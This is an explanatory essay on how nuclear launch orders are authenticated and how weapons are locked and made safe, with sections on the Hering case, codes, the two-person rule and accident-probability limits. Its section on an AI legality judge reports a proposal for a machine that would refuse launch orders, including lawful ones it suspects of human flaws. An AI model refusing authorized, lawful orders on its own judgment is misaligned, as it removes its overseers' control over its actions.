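# Authorization checks and legality judgments in the control of weapons

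## Authorized orders and lawful orders

Armed forces control their most dangerous weapons largely by controlling the orders to use them. In the United States, codes, locks and launch procedures establish that an order to fire a nuclear weapon comes from the president, the only person entitled to give one. Whether the order is lawful depends on what it requires and on the circumstances, and a code contains no information about either. This distinction now also matters outside the nuclear field, because some lawyers have proposed AI systems that would assess military orders and refuse the unlawful ones.

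Major Harold Hering of the US Air Force encountered this difference in 1973. He had flown rescue helicopters in Vietnam and was training at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California to become a missile launch officer, one of the people who turn the keys in an underground bunker. He asked his instructor how he could know that a launch order "came from a sane president", according to a retelling on the history website Bunk, *What if the President Ordering a Nuclear Attack isn't Sane?*. The instructor told him to put the question in writing. Decades later, Hering read from his letter for a radio documentary, Radiolab's *Nukes* (2017). In the letter, he worried that he might one day have to launch on an "invalid, unlawful order". He wrote that he would turn his key, but with a conflict of conscience, because he would be putting blind faith in one man's judgment.

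The Air Force pulled him out of training about six days before graduation. Superiors told him to have more faith in the country's leaders, and that he had no "need to know". When he persisted, the service withheld his promotion to lieutenant colonel, took away his flight status and security clearance, and permanently disqualified him from work with nuclear weapons. He exhausted his appeals, and the Air Force ordered him to retire. He became a long-haul truck driver and later a counselor with the Salvation Army. He told Ron Rosenbaum, who wrote Slate's *An Unsung Hero of the Nuclear Age* (2011), that he would ask the question again.

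General Russell Dougherty, who headed Strategic Air Command, remembered the case differently. He said Hering kept promising to turn the key and then adding conditions: he would do it if he thought the order was legal, or if he thought the launch was necessary. Hering flatly denied this when Radiolab read it to him. His letter supports him, since it makes the promise with a reservation of conscience but no condition. But an earlier interview that Slate quotes gives some support to Dougherty's account. In it, Hering said that an officer must do what is right for the nation "despite any orders to the contrary". Either way, the Air Force's concern is understandable. Sonya McMullen, a missile officer from 1997 to 2001, told Radiolab that deterrence fails if the other side doubts that the crews will fire.

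Hering's question was about an order's merit, but the Air Force had taught him only about its source. He had no complaint about the checks on the crews, in which two officers each decode an order and confirm it with the other. He also conflated sanity with lawfulness, though a sane president can order a massacre and a deranged one can order a strike that the law permits. Lawfulness is easier to assess because there is a body of rules to test an order against.

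The arrangement that troubled him is called "sole authority", which means that the president alone can order the use of US nuclear weapons and needs nobody's agreement. The Congressional Research Service, which prepares analysis for the US Congress, derives this power from the president's constitutional role as commander in chief and notes that neither Congress nor the military can overrule the order. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025), a study for the Federation of American Scientists, traces it largely to policy tradition, which the National Security Council first wrote down in 1948. William Perry, a former secretary of defense, told Radiolab that a president could go ahead even if everybody in the room thought it was a bad idea. The power still has a legal limit, because service members must obey legal orders and disobey illegal ones. But the Congressional Research Service expects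 that doubts about legality would more likely lead to consultations and a changed order than to a refusal.

### Source and content

Authentication means checking that a message comes from the sender it names and that nobody has altered it on the way. An authorization check also establishes that the sender is entitled to give the order. A message can be authentic without being authorized. In 1974 James Schlesinger, then secretary of defense, grew so worried about President Nixon's behavior that he told officers to clear any nuclear launch order with him or with Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state. The instruction was authentic because it came from Schlesinger, but as Knight-Boyle points out, officers in the launch chain had no obligation to follow it. For a nuclear launch order itself, the two tests are nearly the same, because only the president may give one and showing that the message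 is the president's settles both.

A legality judgment is a decision on whether carrying out the order would be lawful, given what it tells people to do and the facts. The table shows the combinations of authorized or unauthorized and lawful or unlawful orders. It uses a conventional strike to keep the law simple and assumes that each check works perfectly.

| Order | Example | Authorization check | Legality judgment |
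|---|---|---|---|
| Authentic and lawful | A commander entitled to order strikes sends a crew against an enemy missile battery in empty desert | Passes | Passes |
| Authentic and unlawful | The same commander orders the crew to destroy a village in revenge for an ambush | Passes | Fails |
| Forged but lawful in content | An intruder on the radio network, posing as the commander, orders the strike on the missile battery | Fails | Passes |
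| Forged and unlawful | The intruder orders the destruction of the village | Fails | Fails |

An order is "lawful in content" if the law of war would permit the strike had the right person ordered it. A crew should still refuse the intruder's order to hit the missile battery, because the intruder has no authority to order an attack. So neither the codes nor a legality judge could replace the other, even if one of them worked perfectly.

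Nuclear procedures guard heavily against forged orders, with coded locks on the weapons (permissive action links) and a rule that no one may have access to a weapon alone. Knight-Boyle rates the chance of an accidental or unauthorized launch as extremely low. The first safeguard against an authentic but unlawful order is legal review. Lawyers review prepared strike options in advance, and they review new options drawn up during a crisis more quickly. After that, the only safeguard is the senior officers who receive the president's order at the command center, and probably the head of US Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces. These officers can see the warning data and ask what is going on.

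Launch crews cannot judge whether an order is lawful, and Hering was asking for a judgment from the position in the system least equipped to make one. Crews receive an order with effectively no context, not even whether the United States is under attack, and they presume that whatever comes down the chain of command is legal.

### Always and never

According to the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter on the combined safety, security and control of the stockpile ("surety"), a nuclear weapon must always detonate on its intended target when the president authorizes it, and never in any other circumstances or for any other reason. Nuclear engineers call this standard "always/never", and designers have put numerical limits on parts of the "never".

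That formula does not mention lawfulness. A weapon that detonates on the president's authentic order meets the requirement even if the order was a crime, and a weapon that failed to detonate on that order would violate it. The engineers left lawfulness out deliberately. They promised that the weapon would respond to the right person's order and would not go off in a fire, crash or lightning strike, and they left the choice of target to the president.

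Extending the same promise to lawfulness would mean always carrying out lawful orders and never carrying out unlawful ones. This can fail in two ways. Wrongful compliance is carrying out an unlawful order, and false refusal is refusing a lawful one. A crew could easily avoid false refusal by obeying every order, or wrongful compliance by refusing every order, but avoiding both errors at once is difficult.

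Military law punishes both disobeying a lawful order and obeying an unlawful one, but disobeying is riskier for the person receiving the order. Ghiotto, in *(Un)lawful Orders*, a 2024 law review article, describes the case of Kisala, a service member who refused an order to take the anthrax vaccine. A court-martial convicted him and sentenced him to thirty days' confinement, reduction to the lowest rank and a bad-conduct discharge. On appeal the court held that an order is presumed lawful and that a subordinate "disobeys at his own peril". In wartime the maximum penalty for disobeying a lawful order is death. Someone who obeys an unlawful order can often plead the order as a defense. Ghiotto concludes that service members have an incentive to follow any presidential order that looks superficially legal. With nuclear weapons, disobedience also carries a strategic risk. Dumbacher explains in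 *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?* that deterrence depends on the belief that the military would retaliate as soon as the president gave a legal order.

### The law that applies

Most of the relevant rules belong to the law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, states them in their standard form. The United States has signed the protocol but not ratified it. Knight-Boyle nevertheless lists distinction, proportionality and military necessity among the standards that any US nuclear strike must meet.

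Distinction is the rule that attackers must tell civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and may direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Attacking the village in the table would break this rule, whatever the commander's reasons.

Proportionality applies once the target is legitimate. It forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Civilian deaths alone do not make an attack unlawful. Neither does a bad outcome, because the test is based on what the attacker could expect beforehand. The treaty does not specify how much civilian harm a given military advantage can justify.

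Article 57 of the protocol adds the duty to take feasible precautions. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must choose weapons and tactics with the aim of sparing civilians, and they must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive. So an order can be lawful when a commander gives it and become unlawful before anyone carries it out. An authentication code cannot reflect this change, because later events do not alter who sent the order. The duty to cancel a missile attack can only be met before launch, because nobody can recall or disarm missiles in flight.

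Soldiers do not have to run this whole analysis on every order. Their duty to refuse applies to manifestly unlawful orders, those that any reasonable person receiving them would plainly see were illegal. An order to shoot prisoners is the usual example. In US courts-martial, Ghiotto explains, a defendant may plead superior orders unless he knew the order was unlawful or "a person of ordinary sense and understanding" would have known it. Countries differ on how far the duty to disobey extends. Many unlawful orders are not manifestly unlawful. An order to carry out a strike with excessive expected civilian harm is often one of these, because the person who pulls the trigger rarely knows both the expected harm and the military advantage. The strike is still unlawful, though the law may excuse that person.

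### What an AI legality judge would be

An AI legality judge would be a system that takes in an order and information about the situation, then outputs "comply", "refuse" or "ask". The information might include sensor data on the target, estimates of how many civilians are nearby, the purpose of the attack and the applicable rules of engagement. A refusal would stop the weapon, or at least that system's part in firing it. The judge would be used alongside the codes, to assess orders that had already passed the authorization check.

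In 2021, the lawyers Grimal and Pollard proposed a machine of this sort in *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders* and applied the idea to its most extreme case, the refusal of a nuclear launch. Their system would continuously assess proportionality and verify the target. It would also look for human flaws behind the order, such as revenge or self-preservation, and reject even a lawful order if it found human error in it. That last power goes beyond judging legality, because a system that checked only legality would have to accept a lawful order given out of spite.

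An officer who doubts an order can also ask for more information, an option that people tend to leave out and that may be the most useful. General Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that an officer who received an unexpected nuclear order should raise a hand and, without saying no, tell the president that "we need more information". That works when there is time. If enemy missiles were already on their way, a president would have less than ten minutes to decide, and a request for more facts could amount to a refusal. Asking also carries a risk for the officer. Hering had only asked a question, and his superiors took it as a sign that he was unreliable.

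US policy already reserves the decision to use nuclear weapons for humans, a commitment that the American and Chinese presidents both affirmed in 2024, according to Dumbacher, who worked on it in government. A machine that could only withhold compliance would never make that decision, though it could keep a president's decision from taking effect. People disagree about whether anyone should build such a machine, for nuclear or conventional weapons. Under one position, commanders and their lawyers judge whether an order is lawful, and machines confirm only who sent it. Under the opposite position, an AI would judge each order against the law and the facts and refuse the ones it found unlawful. Under a more limited proposal, machines would enforce fixed rules that people wrote in advance, such as a ban on firing at a listed hospital, and humans would make any decision that requires judgment.

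## How codes and the two-person rule check that an order is authentic

All three proposals would keep the existing check on who sent an order. For a US nuclear launch, someone at each step of that check compares a newly arrived code with one already on hand, and the order goes forward if they match.

### From the president to the crew

The president carries a plastic card, the "biscuit", with a random code that a machine at the National Security Agency generates every day. After choosing a strike, the president contacts a command center, most likely the National Military Command Center at the Pentagon. The officers there ask for the code and check that it matches, which takes a few seconds according to *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*, by Blair (2018), a former missile launch officer. A match shows that the caller has the president's card, but it does not unlock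 any weapon. Knight-Boyle calls it a common misconception that the president holds "the nuclear codes".

Having the president's authentication card does not prove that someone is the president. After President Reagan was shot in 1981, the hospital threw away his clothes with the card still in them, and the FBI recovered it from a trash can.

Once satisfied that the order is authentic, the officers turn it into an emergency action message, an encrypted text reportedly about 150 characters long. It gives the war plan, the time to begin, an authentication code and a code that unlocks the weapons. Within a minute or two, the message goes directly to the submarines, bombers and underground launch centers. Strategic Command receives it at the same moment as the crews, and Blair expects that a cancellation from Strategic Command would almost certainly arrive too late.

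Each crew opens a locked safe, takes out a sealed card and compares its code with the authentication code in the message. A match shows that the message came from a command center, because only those centers hold the codes that go into a launch order. It does not show directly that the order came from the president, whose code goes only as far as the command center. Blair says the crews "assume" that it did. They rely on officers at the command center to have checked the president's code properly.

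For much of the Cold War, an authentic order to use nuclear weapons could have come from someone other than the president without anyone breaking a rule. In 1959 President Eisenhower approved instructions that let certain commanders authorize nuclear use against a major attack if they could not reach the president in time. Standing orders from 1957 to 1968 provided for an automatic "full nuclear response" against the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack. Later presidents cut back this advance authority, and the last formal grant appears to have ended in 1992. The codes could show that an order came from someone entitled to give it, but who was entitled depended on the policy at the time.

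### Permission to fire and ability to fire

The message contains two kinds of code, and the political scientist Peter Feaver stresses the difference between them. The authorization message gives a crew permission to fire, while the enabling code removes a physical obstacle to firing. A crew therefore needs the enabling code to carry out a valid order, but having the code does not permit it to fire without one. Bellovin (2004), in *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography*, notes that the satchel that accompanies the president holds authorization codes, which would not unlock any weapon.

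Crews of the silo-based Minuteman missiles carry out the two steps separately. First they enter the unlock code from the message, which enables the missiles. An officer who manages these codes told Air Force Global Strike Command, which runs the missiles and bombers, that this is like cocking a pistol. Then the two officers of a crew turn their keys together at the time given in the order, which counts as one "launch vote". Five crews share control of 50 missiles, and two votes are enough to launch them. Knight-Boyle points out that the missiles could therefore launch even if six of the ten officers refused.

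That arrangement serves the "always" half of the engineers' requirement, since a few dead or unwilling officers cannot block an authentic order. For the "never" half, Air Force Global Strike Command describes an inhibit code that any other officer on duty in the area can send to prevent an erroneous launch.

On a submarine, a launch reportedly takes four officers, and the captain and the executive officer must open a safe to get the firing key. Blair adds that if an order arrived without an earlier rise in alert, the boat would surface to confirm it. In this unusual case, the circumstances of an order would lead the crew to check it again, but they would still be checking whether it is genuine. Bomber crews need a code from outside before they can arm their weapons.

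### What makes a coded order hard to forge

The real authentication codes are secret, but the security engineer Ross Anderson's textbook chapter *Nuclear Command and Control* (2020) explains the principle with a small example. A commander and a subordinate agree in advance on a secret, single-use key. The order will be a three-digit number. Under the key, even numbers mean "attack Russia" and odd numbers mean "attack China", and a genuine order must leave a remainder of 12 when divided by 337. The valid numbers are 012 and 686 for Russia and 349 for China.

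An enemy who takes over the radio link and knows the scheme but not the key has one chance in 337 of sending a number that the subordinate will accept. A faster computer would not help, because all 337 remainders are equally likely given what the enemy knows.

The same code offers no protection against an enemy who alters a real order. Someone who intercepts the number 12, and knows that it means Russia, can add 337 and send 349, which redirects the missiles to China and always passes the check. A better scheme would use a separate secret remainder for each order, say 12 for Russia and 205 for China. An enemy who saw a valid order for one would then learn nothing about the remainder for the other, and would again have a one in 337 chance of guessing it. Designers have to limit the risk of both forged and altered orders.

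### Locks on the weapons

Authentication protects against false orders, but not against people who already have a weapon and act without an order. By the early 1960s, the United States had thousands of weapons on allied bases in Europe. An inspection team found planes on runways in Germany and Turkey with nuclear weapons aboard and foreign pilots in the cockpits. The only sign of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. When the team asked what he would do if the pilot suddenly took off, he said he would shoot the pilot, and Harold Agnew, a weapons physicist on the team, told him to shoot the bomb instead.

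In June 1962 President Kennedy signed National Security Action Memorandum 160 (NSAM 160), which ordered permissive action links for the weapons assigned to NATO. Anderson puts the number of these weapons at 7,000. The order came four months before the Cuban missile crisis, though Anderson presents it as a response to the crisis. Bellovin says the original motive was distrust of allies. The declassified papers also mention protection against "individual psychotics" and against troops who might use the weapons without permission in a tense moment. The locks could stop a deranged officer, but they did not address Hering's worry about a deranged president, because the president's order releases the code.

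American generals resisted the locks because they resented the suggestion that the country could not trust its own military, and they feared that a lock would fail when they needed the weapon. Many also thought Kennedy was too young and too liberal, according to *When your security is too secure* (Bellovin, 2025). The generals came to accept the locks because they could move locked weapons close to the front without handing usable bombs to any Soviet unit that overran the position.

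The designers could not put one code in every weapon, because a technician who serviced a single lock might learn the code for all of them. They considered codes that only a small batch of weapons would share. Presidents later wanted to release some batches and not others, so the locks came to accept several codes, including codes for testing and for changing the code itself. The published categories show how the codes grew:

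| PAL category | Code | Main features | Possible codes | Chance of a correct guess in ten tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 4 digits | A for missiles; B for bombs, with control from the cockpit | 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| C and D | 6 digits | Limited tries; D accepts different codes for different groups of weapons | 1 million | 1 in 100,000 |
| F | 12 digits | Similar to D, with a longer code | 1 trillion | 1 in 100 billion |

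The ten tries are only an illustration. If there are N equally likely codes and a thief makes k different guesses, the chance that all of them miss is

(N − 1)/N × (N − 2)/(N − 1) × … × (N − k)/(N − k + 1) = (N − k)/N,

because each numerator cancels the next denominator. The chance that one guess succeeds is therefore k/N. Ten tries against a million codes give 10/1,000,000, or one in 100,000. Ten tries against a trillion give one in 100 billion. A lock that accepts five different codes makes either figure five times worse.

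Limiting the number of tries matters most for shorter codes. With no limit and one guess a second, someone could try a million codes in under 12 days, while a trillion would take almost 32,000 years. These figures can be calculated from the number of possible codes without testing the lock, and they hold as long as the code is random and secret.

Bellovin reports that a weapon with a modern lock permanently disables itself after too many wrong codes. This helps prevent unauthorized use but makes authorized use less reliable, since a crew that kept mistyping under fire would disable its own weapon. Longer codes are harder to guess, but according to Anderson, the weapons laboratories found that people could not use passwords of more than 12 digits in battlefield conditions.

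The Department of Defense describes two further protections, each fitted to only some weapons. One automatically damages or destroys critical components when it senses an attempt to reach them. The other lets people disable a warhead without an explosion. Anderson quotes the aim of the whole effort, which is that a thief with the weapon, its drawings and the skills of a national laboratory should still be unable to detonate it without the code.

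The right code alone is not enough to set off a warhead. US designers follow a rule of "authorization, environment, intent". The national command authority must have authorized the use, the weapon must detect the conditions of its delivery, such as a missile's flight, and the officer in charge must give an unmistakable command. "Intent" here means only that someone meant to fire. The environment and intent conditions involve stronglinks, switches that mainly guard against accidents.

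### What the second person adds

The Department of Defense requires at least two people to be present whenever anyone has authorized access to a nuclear weapon, whether to service it, move it or launch it. Both must have passed a reliability program that includes a background investigation, a medical screening and an interview, and they are evaluated again later. Both must also know the task well enough to detect an incorrect or unauthorized action, so a guard who only watches the door does not count. For example, a technician should notice a colleague opening a part of the weapon that the job does not involve, and a launch officer should notice a misread character in a code.

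The benefit of the two-person rule depends on the two people checking independently. Suppose each of them misses one wrong action in 100. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only one in 10,000. If the second person accepts the first person's judgment without checking half the time, the pair will miss about one in 200, which is only twice as good as one person alone.

In 2007, airmen at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota mistakenly loaded six missiles with live nuclear warheads onto a plane that flew them to Louisiana. The warheads were missing for 36 hours. Anderson lists five checks that should have caught the error. The handlers in the storage area had an out-of-date schedule. The ground crew did not wait for the inspection to finish, and did not look through the glass portholes that would have shown the warheads were real. The driver called in the identification numbers,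 but nobody at the control center checked them. The navigator did not look at the wing that carried the live missiles. Five independent checkers who each miss one error in ten would together miss only one in 100,000. But the airmen at Minot had replaced the official procedure with an informal checklist.

Secret sharing can enforce a requirement for several people more strictly than a checklist can. In this method, which two cryptographers invented independently in 1979, each person holds a piece of information that is useless on its own. If the unlock code is 5, for example, a designer can draw the line y = 5 + 3x, give one official the point (1, 8) and another the point (2, 11), and destroy the drawing. Together the officials can redraw the line and see that it crosses the vertical axis at 5. Neither can work out the code alone, because a line through a single point could cross the axis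 at any value. Anderson explains that planners wanted such schemes so that a set combination of officials or commanders could still release the weapons if an attack killed the president and the lawful successors.

A launch order identifies the strike only by its plan, and the crew enters the plan's number into a computer that already holds the targets. Two careful officers can catch each other's mistakes and correctly conclude that the order is valid, but having a second officer does not tell either of them what they are about to hit or why.

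People whose agreement is required can do more than check that an order is authentic when they have facts and a real choice. During the Cuban missile crisis, American destroyers dropped practice depth charges near the Soviet submarine B-59 to force it to surface. The captain thought war had begun and wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo at the American aircraft carrier. The boat's three senior officers had to agree, and one of them, Vasily Arkhipov, refused. Arkhipov was deciding whether to fire at all, not authenticating an order, and he was present for the events on which the decision depended.

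In the American system, the two-person rule covers everyone except the president. Blair describes a proposal by the law and security scholars Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman to add two officials when a president orders the first use of nuclear weapons. The secretary of defense would confirm that the order came from the president, and the attorney general would certify that it was legal. Blair warns that the attorney general's certification would be a rubber stamp unless firm legal guidelines were worked out beforehand. Congress has also stated as policy that AI should not compromise "the validation of communication from command authorities", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025). That policy is relevant to any plan to give an AI one of the two places in a launch crew.

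### Late locks and the all-zeros dispute

The locks spread slowly. A listing in President and the Bomb's *Document Library* shows that the government gave the NATO program the highest national priority in March 1963. Yet in 1974 some American weapons in Greece or Turkey still had no PALs, and in 1981 about half of those in Europe still relied on the old mechanical combination locks. Among forces under purely American control, bombers got coded locks in 1970, Minuteman missiles in 1977 and submarines in 1997, according to Blair.

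The submarines were the last to require a code from outside, partly because they are meant to retaliate even after the government has gone, when there may be no one left to send it. Sending a code to a submerged submarine is also slow. Bellovin notes that the slowest radio link transmits about one bit a minute, so a random 12-digit code would take about 40 minutes. Until 1997, an American crew that had lost contact with its commanders was still technically able to launch. Britain chose to keep that ability for its own crews. Its submarines carry the arming material in safes under the officers' control, with a letter from the prime minister on when to use the weapons.

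The history of the Minuteman locks is disputed. In a 2004 essay, Blair wrote that the Air Force had set the unlock code to eight zeros because it worried more about a delayed launch than an unauthorized one. When the House Armed Services Committee later asked whether this was true, the Air Force replied that such a code "has never been used to enable" a Minuteman, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014).

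Blair (2015) answered by citing the Air Force's own manuals. According to the 1973 edition, crews normally keep the eight code switches at 00000000. The launch checklist has a step for turning one switch to "enable" but none for entering any other code. The first reference to an unlock code is in the March 1978 revision of the checklist.

The best evidence that launch centers held the enable code before 1977, whatever its digits were, is the 1977 official history of Strategic Air Command, which Blair quotes. The command wanted to let one officer of each crew sleep during a shift, which would weaken the two-person rule. (Blair says crews had been sleeping on duty all along.) To compensate, according to the history, the command had to remove the enable code from the launch center and install a panel that worked only with a code sent in the launch order. Bellovin attributes the change to Blair's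 complaint to Congress, but the official history describes a different motive.

The Air Force may have a narrow defense in a view Anderson mentions, that the zeros were "just the use control code" and not the code that authorized a launch. But Blair's claim was about the code that enabled the missiles, so this view does not contradict it. Before 1977, Minuteman crews did not need an enabling code from outside. They still needed an authentic order for permission to fire, and the two keys and the second crew's vote were still obstacles to a lone officer. The officers in the launch center did not have to guess the enabling code, whereas a thief with ten tries at a random eight-digit code would have one chance in ten million.

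## How nuclear engineers put a number on "never"

Coded locks keep unauthorized people from using a nuclear weapon. Accidents are a separate problem, because a crash or a fire can send electricity through a weapon's circuits without anyone entering a code. Engineers expressed the "never" requirement for accidents as a number.

Early American weapons carried little risk of an accidental nuclear explosion, because crews kept the nuclear core apart from the rest of the bomb until shortly before use. In the late 1950s designers moved to "sealed-pit" weapons, which have the core permanently inside. These were quicker to use, but only switches and sensors kept electrical power away from the firing circuits. This protection was fragile, according to *One in a Million, Given the Accident* by Weaver, an engineer at Sandia National Laboratories, which designs many of the non-nuclear parts of American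 weapons. A 28-volt signal from the aircraft turned many of the switches from "safe" to "ready". A loose wire could supply the same voltage, and a bored crew member could move the control by playing with it.

### Goldsboro

On January 24, 1961, a B-52 bomber carrying two hydrogen bombs broke up in the air over Goldsboro, North Carolina. One bomb fell free and broke apart on impact, while the other came down by parachute with little damage. The breakup and the fall had damaged or activated three of the second bomb's four safety mechanisms, and only a switch still set to "safe" kept the firing signal from the explosives. Parker Jones, a Sandia engineer who reviewed the case in 1969, called this switch a "simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch". He added that other bombs had flown with the same type of switch already on, because of shorted wires or human error.

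The four mechanisms had offered much less protection than their number suggested. Some safety devices of the period relied on a change in air pressure or acceleration to indicate that a crew had released the bomb. But a bomb that falls out of a disintegrating plane goes through almost the same conditions as one dropped on purpose. *A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety* (Donnell, 2011) lists this among the main lessons of Goldsboro and concludes that designers should expect fire, crushing, shock and stray electricity in a single accident, and in the worst possible order.

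The military had already tried to decide how much risk was acceptable. An early Department of Defense study, which Weaver summarizes, assumed that the public would tolerate accidental nuclear explosions about as often as major natural disasters. It recommended a maximum chance of one in 100,000 per year for hydrogen bombs and one in 125 per year for the less powerful atomic bombs. A second study put the chance of an accidental explosion at one in 10 million over the lifetime of a weapon in storage. But for weapons loaded onto planes, it estimated a one-in-five chance that a hydrogen bomb would go off in any decade, and treated an atomic bomb explosion as certain.

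### The 1968 limits

By the mid-1960s, the requirements for a new warhead typically limited the probability of a premature nuclear detonation to one in a million. They did not say whether this meant per weapon, per year or for the whole stockpile. Stevens (2001), in *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories*, a history by the engineer who led Sandia's first department for nuclear weapon safety, recounts how Carl Walske, the defense secretary's assistant for atomic energy, noticed the political danger in this. Stevens illustrates it with a round figure of 10,000 weapons. If the limit applied to each of them, the risk to the country would be about

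10,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 1/100.

No official could defend a one in 100 chance of an accidental nuclear explosion. Sandia's engineers explained that they had meant one in a million per accident. Walske suggested a separate and stricter limit for everyday conditions, and the discussion settled on one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime. For the same 10,000 weapons, that brought the national figure for everyday conditions down to

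10,000 × 1/1,000,000,000 = 1/100,000,

which Stevens calls "probably an acceptable level of risk".

Walske issued the new standards on March 14, 1968, less than two months after a B-52 with four nuclear bombs crashed near Thule, Greenland. The talks had begun the year before, so the crash did not prompt them. Engineers and officials had based the standards on what the government could accept, without measuring how safe any existing weapon was. Walske wrote that he expected the standards to add nothing to the time or cost of developing weapons, which suggests that he thought current designs were already close to meeting them.

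The "Walske criteria" are still in force with small changes of wording:

| Situation | Maximum probability of a premature nuclear detonation |
|---|---|
| Normal conditions, such as storage, transport and routine operations | 1 in 1 billion per weapon lifetime |
| Abnormal conditions, such as a plane crash, a fire or a lightning strike | 1 in 1 million per accident or exposure |
| The conventional explosive around the core goes off at a single point, as it might in a crash | 1 in 1 million |

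A detonation counts as nuclear if it releases more energy than four pounds of TNT. The weapon has to stay safe in both normal and abnormal conditions, but it has to still work afterward only if the conditions were normal.

In the Department of Defense's current wording, the limits for normal and abnormal conditions both apply only "prior to receipt of the enabling input signals", which prepare the weapon for use. The equivalent wording in the 1968 letter was "prior to launch" for missile warheads and before the "pre-arm signal" for bombs.

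### Why the accident record could not prove the numbers

Stevens took over the new safety department in 1968. As he saw it, his group would either improve safety by orders of magnitude or go back to ordinary development work. The group soon concluded that nobody could tell from past accidents whether a weapon met the one-in-a-million limit.

Donnell counts 32 accidents in the history of the American stockpile, none of which caused even a partial nuclear detonation. This record is weak evidence that the weapons meet the limit, because it would be unsurprising even at a rate 20,000 times higher. If one accident in 50 set off a weapon, the chance of getting through 32 accidents without a detonation would be 0.98 to the power of 32, or about 52 percent. The record is even weaker evidence about sealed-pit weapons, because some of the early accidents involved bombs without their cores in place.

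Deliberately crashing and burning weapons would not have solved the problem. Donnell writes that it is "impossible to test-in safety" because such tests are extremely expensive, many of them lack facilities, and no number of tests could represent every possible accident.

Another approach was to calculate the risk from the failure rates of the parts. Tom Brumleve, an engineer at Sandia's Livermore site, wanted to base statistical estimates on data from routine testing of stockpile components. Contractors working on the Minuteman missile were using fault trees, diagrams of the combinations of failures that could lead to an unwanted launch. Stevens distrusted the results, which he called tiny and "unsupportable". He and a colleague at Livermore agreed not to attach probabilities to their own safety analyses.

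Experiments soon supported his caution. Designers had assumed that soldered joints would come apart in a fire and that a short circuit would make the weapon a dud. Sandia's engineers tested parts in accident conditions and found that circuit boards melted and made new connections, that wires from opposite sides of a warhead could touch, and that an impact or a stray current could force a switch closed. They filled a room with burned circuit boards to show managers and visiting officials. A failure rate measured on a clean, cool switch was of little use in predicting how the switch would behave in burning jet fuel.

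The engineers therefore stopped trying to predict each accident and looked for a design that would fail safely in any accident, including ones nobody had thought of. Donnell calls this "assured safety", which means keeping dangerous energy away from the parts needed for a detonation until at least one of those parts has permanently stopped working.

### Isolation, incompatibility and inoperability

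Isolation means enclosing the parts needed for a detonation, such as the detonators and the circuit that fires them, in a barrier that keeps out electricity, much as a car's metal body does in a lightning storm. The barrier always leaks a little, so designers have to work out which kinds of energy could set off the weapon and how much of each they can let through.

A perfect barrier would also block the real firing signal, so the barrier includes a stronglink, a rugged mechanical switch that isolates the firing parts and closes only on one specific signal. A wrong signal locks the switch permanently in the safe position.

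Incompatibility means choosing a signal that an accident is very unlikely to imitate. The old switches responded to 28-volt current, and stray current of that kind is common in a wrecked plane. A stronglink needs a "unique signal", which in modern designs is a sequence of 24 pulses of two types, such as long and short. Modern weapons have two stronglinks with different patterns. A person has to enter the first pattern because the weapon does not store it. The second often comes from sensors that have detected the expected flight path, such as a missile's climb out of the atmosphere and return. These switches enforce the "intent" and "environment" parts of the designers' rule, which also requires authorization.

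There are 2^24, or about 17 million, possible sequences of 24 two-way pulses. Cooper (2002) explains in *Mathematical Aspects of Unique Signal Assessment* that the chance of an accident producing the right one can be much higher than one in 17 million, because a damaged circuit might produce mostly long pulses. If 90 percent of the pulses were long and the correct pattern were 24 long pulses, the circuit would produce it about 8 percent of the time, because 0.9^24 is about 0.08.

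Designers prevent this by using 12 pulses of each type. If p is the chance that a pulse is long, and each pulse is independent of the others, the chance of producing the pattern is

p^12 × (1 − p)^12.

This chance of success is largest, at one in 17 million, when p is one half. Any bias lowers it, and with 90 percent long pulses it falls to about one in 3.5 trillion.

The formula does not cover pulses that influence each other, as when a vibrating contact alternates between long and short. Designers also balance the order of the pulses, so that a long pulse follows a long one about as often as it follows a short one. They require equipment to send each pulse separately, so that one fault is less likely to generate several correct pulses in a row. These measures make an accidental match less likely, but Cooper does not claim they give an exact probability for every accident.

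An accident can also bypass the switch. Suppose the chance of an accidental match is one in 17 million, but the chance that electricity jumps around the stronglink and the chance that an impact breaks it open are each one in 4,000. The total risk is then about one in 2,000, nearly all of it from the bypasses, so a longer signal would barely reduce it.

Inoperability deals with accidents that no barrier or stronglink can survive, such as a hot enough fire. Designers therefore include a weaklink, a part needed for detonation that fails early in an accident. It might contain a material that melts at a known temperature, well below the temperature at which the stronglink fails. Ideally the two parts sit close together, so that the same fire heats both. The weaklink then melts first, and by the time the barrier fails, electricity can no longer set off the weapon.

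The engineers need to know only that the weaklink will fail before the barrier. They can check this by testing the materials, without knowing how hot the fire will get or how long it will last. The safeguard needs no human action or power supply during the accident.

### Multiplying the barriers

The fourth principle, independence, connects these devices to the numbers. According to Cooper, Sandia's engineers decided that no single safety device could reach one in a million. They chose to use two safety subsystems and aimed to make each of them significantly better than one in 1,000. If each fails once in 1,000 accidents, and a failure of one does not make a failure of the other more likely, the chance that both fail is

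1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000.

A third barrier of the same quality gives

1/1,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000,000.

These results match the limits for accidents and for normal conditions. Donnell reports that Sandia requires at least three safety subsystems, usually two designed for accidents and one for normal conditions. The method makes an otherwise impossible testing problem more manageable, because engineers can study a device that fails once in 1,000 tries far more easily than one that fails once in a million.

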